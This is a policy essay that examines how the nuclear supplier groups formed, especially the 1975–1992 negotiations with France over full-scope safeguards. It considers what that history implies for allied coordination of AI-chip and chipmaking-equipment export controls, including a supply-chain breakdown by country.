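# Nuclear supplier groups as a model for coordinating semiconductor export controls

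## What nuclear supplier groups are and what is proposed for chips

A supplier group is an informal body of exporting states that agree on common export rules and apply them through their own national laws. The nuclear trade has two such bodies: the Zangger Committee, which first met in 1971, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in 1975. Each keeps a list of nuclear goods and a set of terms on which its members will sell them. Neither has its own inspectors or the power to overrule a member's licensing office.

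Since 2022, the United States and some of its allies have restricted exports to China of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and of the machines that make them. Several writers on AI policy have looked to the nuclear supplier groups as a model for coordinating these controls. Under this model, the states that supply chips and chipmaking equipment would agree on a common list of controlled goods and common terms of sale, as the nuclear suppliers did. Whether they could do so depends partly on how the nuclear groups work and partly on how far chips resemble uranium.

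### Bomb material and what inspectors check

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which sustain the reaction. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes (forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons) behave almost identically. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more. Operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to produce weapons-grade uranium, so a country that buys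 one for its power stations also gets much of what it would need for a bomb.

Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a working reactor, and it stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of the same element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Some reactors, including those that use heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen), suit plutonium production better than others. As the Union of Concerned Scientists notes, getting weapon-usable material is the main constraint on building a bomb, which is why exporters worry so much about the plants and materials that produce it.

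The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what happens to nuclear goods once a country has them. Its safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, aim for what the IAEA calls "early detection of the misuse of nuclear material or technology". According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, a state declares its nuclear material and activities, and the agency compares those declarations with everything else it knows about the state, sends inspectors, follows up inconsistencies and draws a conclusion each year. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Safeguards do not physically stop a government from diverting material, but they raise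 the odds that others find out in time. The agency still has only a limited ability to confirm independently how much material a country holds.

### A treaty clause with two gaps

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, links exports to these inspections. Under Article III.2, parties may export two categories of goods to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes only if the nuclear material concerned is "subject to the safeguards required by this Article". The first category is "source or special fissionable material". Source material is natural or depleted uranium and thorium, while special fissionable material is plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233. The second category is "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material.

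The condition covers equipment "especially designed or prepared", a phrase the treaty does not define, as the Zangger Committee (2026) pointed out in a working paper for that year's NPT review conference. A complete reactor plainly qualifies, but whether a pump or a valve does is open to argument. An exporter whose government reads the phrase strictly can lose the sale to one whose government reads it loosely. Article III also covers exports of equipment but not technology as such, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of American government papers. Under that wording, a supplier could pass on the designs and know-how for an enrichment plant without triggering any safeguards.

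The Zangger Committee, a group of fifteen states that supplied nuclear goods or expected to, met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle what the phrase meant and what procedures exporters should follow, "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Its chairman was Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. By 1972 the states had agreed on two memoranda, one for materials and one for equipment. Together these became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The list did not cover technology. The states decided that the committee would stay informal and that its decisions would not be legally binding.

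Most of the members then wrote identical letters to the head of the IAEA declaring that they would follow the memoranda, and the agency circulated the letters on 3 September 1974. The members had reached their agreement two years earlier, so the committee was not a reaction to India's first nuclear test, which took place three and a half months before the letters were circulated.

### India's test and the second group

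On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Mumbai. Canada had agreed in 1955 to provide the reactor, which started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum. The United States supplied the heavy water.

Both countries had asked for little in return. The Canadian agreement contained only minimal safeguards, the National Security Archive notes, and India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable from the day of the test, reported that India had promised in 1956 to use the heavy water for research into atomic energy and its peaceful uses. In 1970 Washington reminded India in writing that it would not consider using plutonium for explosives of any kind to be consistent with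 that promise. India disagreed. Schneider also reviewed Indian officials' public statements on nuclear policy and found no deception in them. The following month Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy".

A better-drafted Article III.2 would not have prevented this test, because India had refused to sign the NPT and both supply deals were more than a decade older than the treaty. The weak point was the terms of sale. The aftermath also showed the limits of one supplier acting alone. Canada stopped providing reactor fuel and equipment as a penalty, and the Soviet Union replaced those supplies, according to Hungarian diplomatic records discussed in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Export-control specialists call it backfill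 when another supplier, or the target's own industry, replaces a sale that someone refused.

American officials had seen the need for a wider group before the test. In March 1974 an interagency committee recommended talks with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. It worried especially about France, which had stayed out of both the NPT and the Zangger Committee and could undercut everyone else by selling listed goods without safeguards. The test gave the idea political weight, and Kissinger authorised a secret approach to the other suppliers. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, West Germany, Canada, Japan and France met in London, though France agreed to come only after some bargaining. These seven governments became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first guidelines called for restraint in transferring sensitive technology, which partly closed the gap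 that the Zangger Committee had left.

The two bodies have coexisted ever since. The table draws on the most recent paper in which each describes itself. The IAEA published the NSG's as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), and the Zangger Committee's is its 2026 working paper.

| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| First met | 1971 | 1975 |
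| Members in 2026 | 39 | 48 |
| Legal status | Informal; decisions not legally binding; members apply them through national law | Informal; guidelines not legally binding; members apply them through national law |
| What the lists cover | Nuclear material, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, within Article III.2 | A similar trigger list plus related technology; since 1992, a second list of dual-use items |

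A dual-use item has both ordinary commercial uses and a use that governments want to control. The Zangger Committee does not cover such items because they are not especially designed for nuclear work. Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes the NSG as the largest export control regime by membership and its guidelines as the recognised global standard. The NSG is also the more useful of the two models for chips, since almost everything in the semiconductor trade is dual-use.

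### AI chips and the machines behind them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Most descend from graphics processors, which engineers first designed to draw images but which suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for high-end data-centre chips, not the processors in phones and home computers. Developing a leading model often takes thousands of AI chips working together.

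One company usually designs such a chip, using specialised software, and another manufactures it in a fabrication plant. The plant starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, etching tools cut material away, deposition tools add new films, and inspection tools detect faults. The plant repeats this cycle many times, building the circuit up in layers. Finer patterns fit more computing power into the same area of silicon, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

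The machines for this last kind of work come from the Dutch company ASML and are extremely hard to copy. Chinese scientists have built a prototype modelled on ASML's EUV tools in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, according to a December 2025 Reuters report relayed by Business Standard. They still faced major difficulties, especially in matching the precision optics that Western suppliers make, and a prototype is a long way from a machine that a factory can run all day. Other kinds of chipmaking equipment have more than one maker, but a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominate the business.

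Governments control these goods mainly for military reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) traces American policy partly to concern that AI chips could strengthen adversaries' military and advanced computing capabilities. Another report by the service points to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state seeks to use commercial advances in chips and AI for military purposes. Economic rivalry is another reason for the controls. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) defended them as critical to keeping the American lead in AI. McGuire estimated that the best American AI chip was then five times better than the best Chinese one.

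The export controls that began in 2022 cover both finished chips and the machines that make them, as CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes. Controlling only one would let a buyer either import the chips or buy the machines to make them. The United States has since loosened its controls on finished chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Nuclear suppliers face a similar choice between selling reactor fuel and selling enrichment plants, and they treat the plants as the more sensitive export.

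### From uranium to chips

Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. Training turns data into a model, much as enrichment turns uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, one of the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They think chips may be easier to govern in one respect, because some steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company, while each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

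They acknowledge that the comparison fails in three ways. Chips give off no radiation, so border officials cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material, and inspectors cannot use measuring techniques that rely on radiation. A trained model is a file, and anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on far less hardware than the training took, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without fissile material. A capable AI model also has many more uses than enriched uranium. India and the United States could not agree on what "peaceful purposes" meant for one reactor's plutonium, and a seller of general-purpose processors would find such a promise much harder to define.

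The proposals vary a good deal in ambition. According to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would tighten American controls on chipmaking equipment and bring allies, especially the Netherlands and Japan, into line with them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the American controls of October 2022 as the start of a non-proliferation regime for chips, one that already relies on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The most ambitious proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which a central body would authorise and track every transfer of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, with a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders.

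The precedents that the draft treaty cites include the NSG, CoCom and the recent chip controls themselves. CoCom was the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls to deny goods to the Communist bloc. The NSG was set up for a very different purpose. The Soviet Union attended its first meeting, and its members sell to any country that accepts the terms and gives them no reason to suspect a weapons programme. China is now a member of the Zangger Committee. The chip controls so far look more like CoCom, with China as their main target.

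That difference matters for the charge that the NSG is a cartel. French officials feared in 1975 that they were joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves", and countries without a nuclear industry have objected to the group on similar grounds ever since. In its paper in the IAEA circular, the NSG replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply, that each government decides on licence applications for itself, and that few NPT parties have ever been refused. The reply is fair on output and prices, but it does not address the complaint that importers had no part in writing the rules. A chip group set up to keep the most advanced processors out of one country would have trouble giving even that reply, since its purpose would be to limit supply.

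## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group got its members

Before the NSG first met, the American officials planning it worried that it would look like a cartel. In August 1974, three months after the Indian test, Kissinger was offered a choice of two conferences in *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, by Fred Iklé, the agency's director, and Winston Lord, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff. The restricted conference would include the seven governments with the most nuclear technology to sell. The broader one would add nine more, including Sweden, the Netherlands, Australia, South Africa and India.

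The broader conference would have looked less like a sellers' club and included some of the strongest supporters of non-proliferation. But Mexico, Argentina and Brazil would then have wanted seats too, and Iklé and Lord expected India to play "a spoiling role". Seven governments could agree more easily, and France was more likely to attend a small meeting. However, a small meeting would cause resentment among those left out, and perhaps in Tokyo as well, since Japan might not care for a "small cartel-like meeting". To reduce the resentment, Iklé and Lord suggested presenting the seven as a nucleus that could grow. Kissinger chose the small, quiet meeting on 7 September.

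### The approach to Moscow and Paris

Kissinger wanted other governments to share the burden. At a staff meeting that August he said he was reluctant to have the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and asked for an approach to Moscow. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and followed non-proliferation norms in its own dealings, according to the National Security Archive. American officials did not know how it would react to being the only Communist government among American allies. The idea of a nucleus also helped, because they could tell Moscow that its allies might join later. The State Department sent instructions to its Moscow embassy on 17 October 1974.

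The Americans invited the others to discuss five points, which Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, lists from the American archives:

1. Suppliers would cooperate with non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use.
2. They would supply nuclear goods only under IAEA safeguards, which would also cover the nuclear material those goods produced.
3. They would show "special restraint" in supplying weapons-grade material and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing.
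4. They would require recipients to protect materials and plants physically.
5. They might set stringent conditions on sensitive exports to places where these would add to the risk of conflict or instability.

The Americans meant "special restraint" to include full-scope safeguards, which are IAEA safeguards on all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities rather than only on the item supplied.

By late December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. West Germany would come if all the key suppliers did, including France. Japan had not replied. American officials thought neither West Germany nor Japan was likely to join without France. West German firms competed with French ones and stood to lose sales if their government was bound and France's was not.

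France objected to the NPT as discriminatory. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a summit in Martinique that December records President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing telling President Ford that France would not join the treaty but would follow its rules. Giscard was also wary of anything resembling CoCom, where one electronics sale to Poland had taken three years to get through. Kissinger answered that the suppliers would agree only on safeguards, and each country could then sell all the reactors it liked without consulting a central authority. "We just don't want competition in safeguards," he added.

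French officials then went through the five points with the Americans. According to *Page 16 from FCO 66751* (2023), an archive summary of a British Foreign Office record, they had no trouble with the first two. They rejected full-scope safeguards and any general commitment to non-proliferation, and were wary of special terms for unstable regions, but they were interested in safeguarding later plants that a buyer built from French designs. France was already tightening its own policy, though it refused to let others appear to impose it. *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023), a summary from the same file, describes French officials privately telling the Americans that France would voluntarily make its customers accept safeguards on any future reprocessing plant, whether or not they had outside help in building it. The Americans were relieved and decided not to brief other governments for fear of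 offending Paris.

### The assurances to France and what they cost

On 7 April 1975, Jean Sauvagnargues, the French foreign minister, conditionally accepted an exploratory meeting. Kissinger handed the French ambassador a written reply on 18 April, which is the closest thing the NSG has to a founding bargain. The State Department (1975) cabled the text to its Paris embassy the next day.

Kissinger agreed that the suppliers would reach decisions by consensus, without putting pressure on individual governments, which gave France a veto. French officials had already said that the outcome would be "the least common denominator", and George Vest, who handled the talks for the State Department, conceded that this was "the nature of such activities".

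Kissinger also agreed that decisions would not be retroactive, though only "as a general rule". He wanted to be able to raise particular cases, but the suppliers would have to settle those by common agreement too, so France could still refuse. France had contracts to protect, and American intelligence had recently reported that it was signing nuclear export deals, probably with Pakistan and South Korea. The United States ended up arguing about such sales with each seller separately, outside the group.

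The last of the three assurances was that meetings would be informal and confidential. This allowed France to take part without appearing to join the other suppliers against the developing countries. But newspapers soon learned of the meetings, and the secrecy made it harder for the group to rebut the charge that it was a cartel.

The United States also offered France concessions. Kissinger accepted that other suppliers should not discriminate against France for staying out of the NPT, and offered to discuss two French complaints privately. One concerned CoCom, and the other concerned contracts between American and French companies that, in the French view, subjected French exports to American policy. This was a form of extraterritorial control, in which one state restricts exports from another, usually because the goods depend on its technology. France hoped to sell the Soviet Union six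 to twelve power reactors. By September 1975, to get French help in controlling other exports, American negotiators had instructions to promise that Washington would not use those contracts to block a reactor sale it had already approved in CoCom.

### Full-scope safeguards and the French veto

The seven met in London on 23 April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, a report to Kissinger by two National Security Council officials, says they agreed on most things quite easily. A buyer should promise not to make explosives with what it bought, accept IAEA safeguards on it and guard it properly. The same terms should apply to any retransfer of a supplied item to another state.

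The serious disagreement was over enrichment and reprocessing plants. In its paper, the United States proposed that suppliers sell these only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards and a general non-proliferation commitment. France would not support this, and West Germany generally sided with France. The other governments would not accept stricter conditions than France would, whatever they thought of the proposal.

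French diplomats called full-scope safeguards "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and said the approach was alien to their philosophy. The objection had some logic, since France had rejected the treaty on principle and would now have been enforcing one of its main requirements on other countries that had also rejected it. France also had a commercial reason to object, because one of those countries, Pakistan, was a customer for its reprocessing technology. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, complained to Kissinger that October about the "role of crass business interests".

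Stewart reports from British files that, before the group's third meeting, in September 1975, British officials thought four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards, two more would accept them if France did, and France was firmly opposed. A majority vote would have carried the proposal, but it failed under the rule that Kissinger had accepted in April. The two suppliers waiting on France made its position stronger than a single veto, because they could let France refuse and never had to defend a refusal of their own. West Germany was probably one of them, given the side it had taken in April.

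Officials tried several ways around France's opposition to full-scope safeguards. In August Britain explored what it called "contamination", under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. A letter that month expressed the hope that France would dislike this almost as much as the full requirement, and might then accept a compromise that required full-scope safeguards only from buyers of sensitive technology. Instead, in September France proposed a narrower reading of contamination, which covered only the material produced in exported facilities, and called it "the practical equivalent" of full-scope safeguards. It was not really equivalent, because a buyer could still build a separate plant with its own technology, run its own uranium through it and keep inspectors out.

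In a second memorandum, Elliott and Lodal considered whether the United States should insist on much stronger controls. They thought that most of the other suppliers would support at least some of them, and that Washington could probably isolate France and West Germany. But they advised against insisting, because American nuclear exports gave Washington little leverage over either country. Ford had also personally committed himself to much of a secret programme of nuclear assistance to France, and Washington had promised at the outset not to isolate the French. A hard line might also lead to "a collapse of the Suppliers' talks".

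Elliott and Lodal acknowledged that the weaker rules would permit West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil and the French reprocessing arrangements with South Korea and Pakistan, so the promise not to make decisions retroactive hardly mattered to those sales. But they considered the likely agreement a significant accomplishment, because a year earlier they had not known whether France would apply any safeguards at all.

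Canada pressed for full-scope safeguards at the September meeting and then gave way. In October, American and British officials discussed letting France accept a common formula for the disputed paragraph and set out its own position in a separate statement, according to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), another British file summary. A last British compromise in November satisfied nobody, and France would concede only that the group could consider the question again later. The United States also proposed requiring sellers of enrichment and reprocessing plants to stay involved in running them, but the suppliers agreed only to encourage this.

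Even so, the guidelines they completed that month covered more than the item being sold. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum* explained to the White House in early 1976 that if a buyer copied an imported enrichment or reprocessing plant, the copy would come under safeguards too. Elliott and Marcum also thought the talks had changed the views of the French and West German governments. France had reportedly decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology, apparently including the planned sale to South Korea, and it later agreed to cancel the Pakistani plant as well. France did more or less what the Americans wanted on these sales, but it would not accept a common rule obliging it to.

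### From seven governments to fifteen

In November 1975 the seven agreed to enlarge the group in stages. They looked for governments that had asked to join, were or might become nuclear suppliers, and were likely to accept the group's aims. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976. Switzerland waited until it had ratified the NPT and became the fifteenth member at the April 1977 meeting, which *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023) describes from British records.

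Britain wanted the Netherlands to join the group quickly because the two countries, with West Germany, shared the enrichment company Urenco. American officials liked the idea but feared that the Dutch would insist on selling enrichment technology only to NPT parties, which would reopen the quarrel with France. The group considered Australia but left it out, because inviting it for its uranium would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. Members also discussed inviting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

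Enlargement gave the rules wider backing, but it also gave more governments a veto, because any change to the guidelines needed unanimous consent. In 1977 the Americans worried openly that other members would try to block progress by admitting governments opposed to stricter rules, so they made it clear that new admissions would need unanimous consent too.

The larger group did not break the deadlock either. At the April 1977 meeting, Britain and the Soviet Union, an unusual pairing during the Cold War, jointly proposed full-scope safeguards. Most delegations supported the proposal, but France and West Germany held out, even though American diplomats, who had stood aside in 1975, were now lobbying for the change under President Jimmy Carter.

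### The cartel charge and the decision to publish

Developing countries saw the talks as a closed meeting of rich exporters deciding what others could buy, and were deeply suspicious. The *Financial Times* had reported on the state of the talks in October 1975, and further leaks followed. Some members, including the Dutch and the Swedes, also disliked the secrecy, and some in the American Congress criticised it.

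By September 1977 France was saying that the group had achieved its objectives and should stop meeting. The State Department (1977) told its Paris embassy on 15 September to reply that the United States would not agree to end the meetings, expand the group generally or publish the guidelines. It argued that publication could irritate the objecting countries further. Within a week American negotiators had agreed to publication.

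The State Department (1977) set out their reasons in an assessment it sent to its embassies on 23 September. The Soviets had planned to criticize France and West Germany for blocking progress and were threatening to walk out. France was threatening to take no active part in future meetings. The Americans' main aim was now only to keep the group alive, with the question of full-scope safeguards still open. They would have preferred to wait for those safeguards before publishing anything. But they saw some merit in answering the charge that the group was "a secret cartel", since outsiders might well have thought the rules were stricter than they were.

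Each of the fifteen governments sent its own letter to the IAEA, much as the Zangger Committee's members had done in 1974. A British minister confirmed to Parliament in January 1978 that Britain had sent its letter (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 12 January 1978 vol 941 c828W*), and the IAEA published the guidelines in February.

Publication eased complaints about secrecy more than complaints that the suppliers were a cartel. A few months later, French officials were still citing non-members' resentment as a reason not to meet. They argued that a new meeting would revive the feeling that the suppliers were ganging up on everyone else.

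### The quiet years, 1978 to 1991

At the September 1977 meeting France agreed that the suppliers would meet again, as necessary, during 1978, but they never did. French diplomats doubted that another meeting would achieve anything and remained suspicious of making the group an institution, according to *Pages 18-19 from FCO 661098* (2023). *Pages 15-17 from FCO 661098* (2023), from the same British file, reports that the West Germans made similar arguments, that the Soviets were interested and that the Americans were not inclined to press. Both this file and the American assessment of September 1977 place West Germany alongside France, whereas Stewart counts it among the governments that wanted the group to continue.

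Sources differ on whether the early meetings ended in 1977 or 1978. Stewart gives September 1977 as the last full meeting. The NSG's own history, in the IAEA circular, says the meetings ran until 1978, as does William Burr, who edited the National Security Archive collection. The later date makes sense if we include a smaller working group that met on 31 May and 1 June 1978 to discuss what happens when several suppliers attach different conditions to the same goods.

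American priorities had also changed. Carter cared most about stopping the spread of reprocessing, and in 1977 his administration launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a separate study of the risks of different fuel cycles. Some officials wanted to wait for its results before the suppliers met again. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had indefinitely postponed the full-scope question.

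The guidelines stayed in force, and some governments went beyond them. In 1978 the United States passed a law making full-scope safeguards a condition of its exports, and others, including West Germany, eventually did the same. But the suppliers no longer had a place to discuss new problems. When Britain found Pakistan buying industrial parts for an enrichment programme, it had to approach the other manufacturing countries one at a time. In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee instead, partly because it thought developing countries were less likely to call that body a club of nuclear haves.

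### France joins the treaty

Several things changed around 1990. That year, a committee of the NPT review conference recommended that suppliers make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. The conference is open to all parties to the treaty, including importers, so the demand no longer came only from sellers. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme, which made governments much more willing to tighten export rules. As the Cold War ended, France also lost much of its reason to show independence from the treaty.

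The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991. Moscow's representative in Vienna had at first argued that large customers such as India should take part, but Moscow accepted the meeting without them. That month, France signaled that it was ready to change its position on full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering the NPT. It announced in June that it would sign the treaty, and it formally joined on 3 August 1992.

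At a meeting in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992, NSG members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. France had by then dropped its objection to this requirement. British officials noted that most members already had some policy of this kind, but that terms varied and implementation was patchy. Members could still honour existing contracts, as France had insisted in 1975, although the group expected them to bring these into line as soon as possible.

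Once France had decided to join the treaty, it no longer had a reason to object to treaty-style safeguards for its customers, so the other suppliers didn't need to outvote it or find a compromise formula.

### When the group began to work

Histories of the NSG usually treat it as a product of the 1970s. Burr describes a voluntary body that started on a lowest-common-denominator basis but became "an important and enduring institution". Stewart instead dates the functional regime to the 1990s. He argues that in the 1970s the suppliers produced a list and some terms of sale but failed to agree on full-scope safeguards, dual-use goods or how the group would continue to operate. They agreed on these only in 1991 and 1992, when they also added regular meetings and a system for sharing information about refused licences. He blames the delay mainly on France and partly on Carter's change of priorities.

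Burr and Stewart agree on most of the facts, including that the meetings stopped and that the full-scope rule came later. They disagree about what counts as a functioning group, and Stewart has the better case, because a body that does not meet for more than thirteen years cannot add a newly dangerous item to its list or warn its members about a buyer. But the older view is right that the early guidelines had effects, as the French retreat from reprocessing sales suggests.

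Stewart also claims that regular meetings in the 1980s would probably have produced earlier controls on dual-use goods, but his own evidence makes this claim less secure. Britain avoided using the group against Pakistan's purchases partly because France preferred informal contacts, and partly because British officials did not want to give the Soviet Union an opening to exploit the matter. The Soviet Union would still have attended annual meetings, so that second concern would have remained.

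### Living with a reluctant supplier

A supplier group that needs a reluctant government to join must expect its common rules to be no stricter than that government will accept. Other members with doubts can leave the objecting to the hold-out, as West Germany did, so it may look more isolated than it is. A weak first agreement can still be worth accepting to get the hold-out to attend if the alternative is a large exporter bound by no common rules, as the United States judged in 1975.

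The more avoidable mistake was letting one dispute stop the suppliers' other work. France never objected to having a list, so the suppliers could have kept updating theirs while they argued about full-scope safeguards. Governments that want stricter terms can also adopt them alone, as the United States did in 1978, if they are prepared to lose some sales. Acting alone put a stricter standard into practice in several countries long before France accepted it, and left less to negotiate when France changed its position.

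None of this gives the other members much control over timing. France changed its position about seventeen years after the first London meeting, for reasons that had little to do with pressure inside the group. That was slow even for the nuclear trade, where a reactor can run for decades, and AI chips change much faster, with a new generation every year or two.

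## Who supplies chips and chipmaking equipment, compared with nuclear suppliers

France had leverage over the other nuclear suppliers in 1975 because it could sell plants that they wanted to withhold. Whether any government would have similar leverage in a chip group depends on which countries make each product and whether a buyer refused by one country can find a substitute in another. This varies a good deal along the supply chain.

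### From design to finished processor

American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia is by far the largest, AMD is its main rival, and Google and Amazon design processors for their own data centres. Two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, supply most of the design software. Huawei designs AI chips in China, but the US government can control the leading designs from outside China without other governments' agreement.

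None of these American designers owns a chip factory. They send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies, and usually choose Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's share of world foundry revenue reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), which uses the same data, lists South Korea's Samsung second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent.

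Those shares cover every kind of contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for laptops and household goods, so they are a poor guide to who can make AI chips. According to TrendForce's explanation of the figures in JRJ's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026), AI processors kept TSMC's advanced production lines full. TrendForce attributes SMIC's 20 percent revenue growth in one quarter to early orders for PCs and laptops, supporting chips for AI servers, networking parts and a shortage of flash memory. SMIC could overtake Samsung in this ranking without making any leading AI processors. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel manufacture at the leading edge, and Intel works mainly on its own designs. A control on leading-edge manufacture would therefore need Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to take part.

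An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. SK Hynix and Samsung make it in South Korea, and the American company Micron is the third large producer. The same three companies are the big makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which the stacks are built. The South Korean and American governments could together cut off the supply of high-bandwidth memory, at least until a Chinese producer such as CXMT can supply it too.

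### The machines, their parts and the materials

ASML describes itself as the world's only maker of EUV lithography machines. In 2019, the Dutch government stopped granting licences to ship them to China, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, and no other country could supply a machine instead.

Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most capable of them, called immersion machines, keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML dominates this market too, but Japan's Nikon also sells immersion machines. CSIS notes that in 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for machines that project patterns onto wafers.

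Immersion and EUV machines are partial substitutes. Under the Rayleigh criterion, the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ depends on the optics and the process. With k₁ at 0.3, an immersion machine (wavelength 193 nanometres, NA 1.35) prints features of about 43 nanometres, and a standard EUV machine (13.5 nanometres, NA 0.33) prints features of about 12 nanometres. A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 43 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. This multi-patterning adds steps, cost and defects, but Chinese firms have used it to make more advanced chips than their older immersion machines could otherwise produce, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. Export controls therefore had to cover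 immersion machines as well as EUV, so the Netherlands could no longer enforce them alone and needed Japan to take part.

ASML depends on German companies for parts of its machines. Carl Zeiss SMT develops the projection optics, and Trumpf supplies lasers. The Dutch government licenses exports of the finished machines regardless of Germany's position. But Chinese engineers trying to build their own machines would like to buy the parts, and the German government's decisions affect whether they can.

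The main firms in etching and deposition are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. KLA, another American company, leads in inspection, where it competes with ASML and Japan's Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec. In 2022 the US Commerce Department listed eleven types of advanced tool for which it saw no foreign substitute. Japanese firms lead in the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive film that takes the pattern. Japan is also the most important source of photoresist and other very pure materials, though Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States have producers too.

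China supplies some of the raw materials. In 2025 it restricted exports of certain rare earth elements and extended the rules to foreign products containing them. It then suspended the restrictions until 10 November 2026 under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML, whose machines contain magnets, had begun preparing for such restrictions in early 2024 and reported no material effect on customers.

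| Stage | Main firms outside China | Governments that would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Leading-edge manufacture | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
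| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan; for some tools, the United States alone |
| Inspection | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec, ASML | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
| Optics and lasers for EUV | Zeiss, Trumpf | Germany |
| Photoresist, wafers and other materials | Mostly Japanese firms, with others in Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States | Japan and, for most materials, several others |

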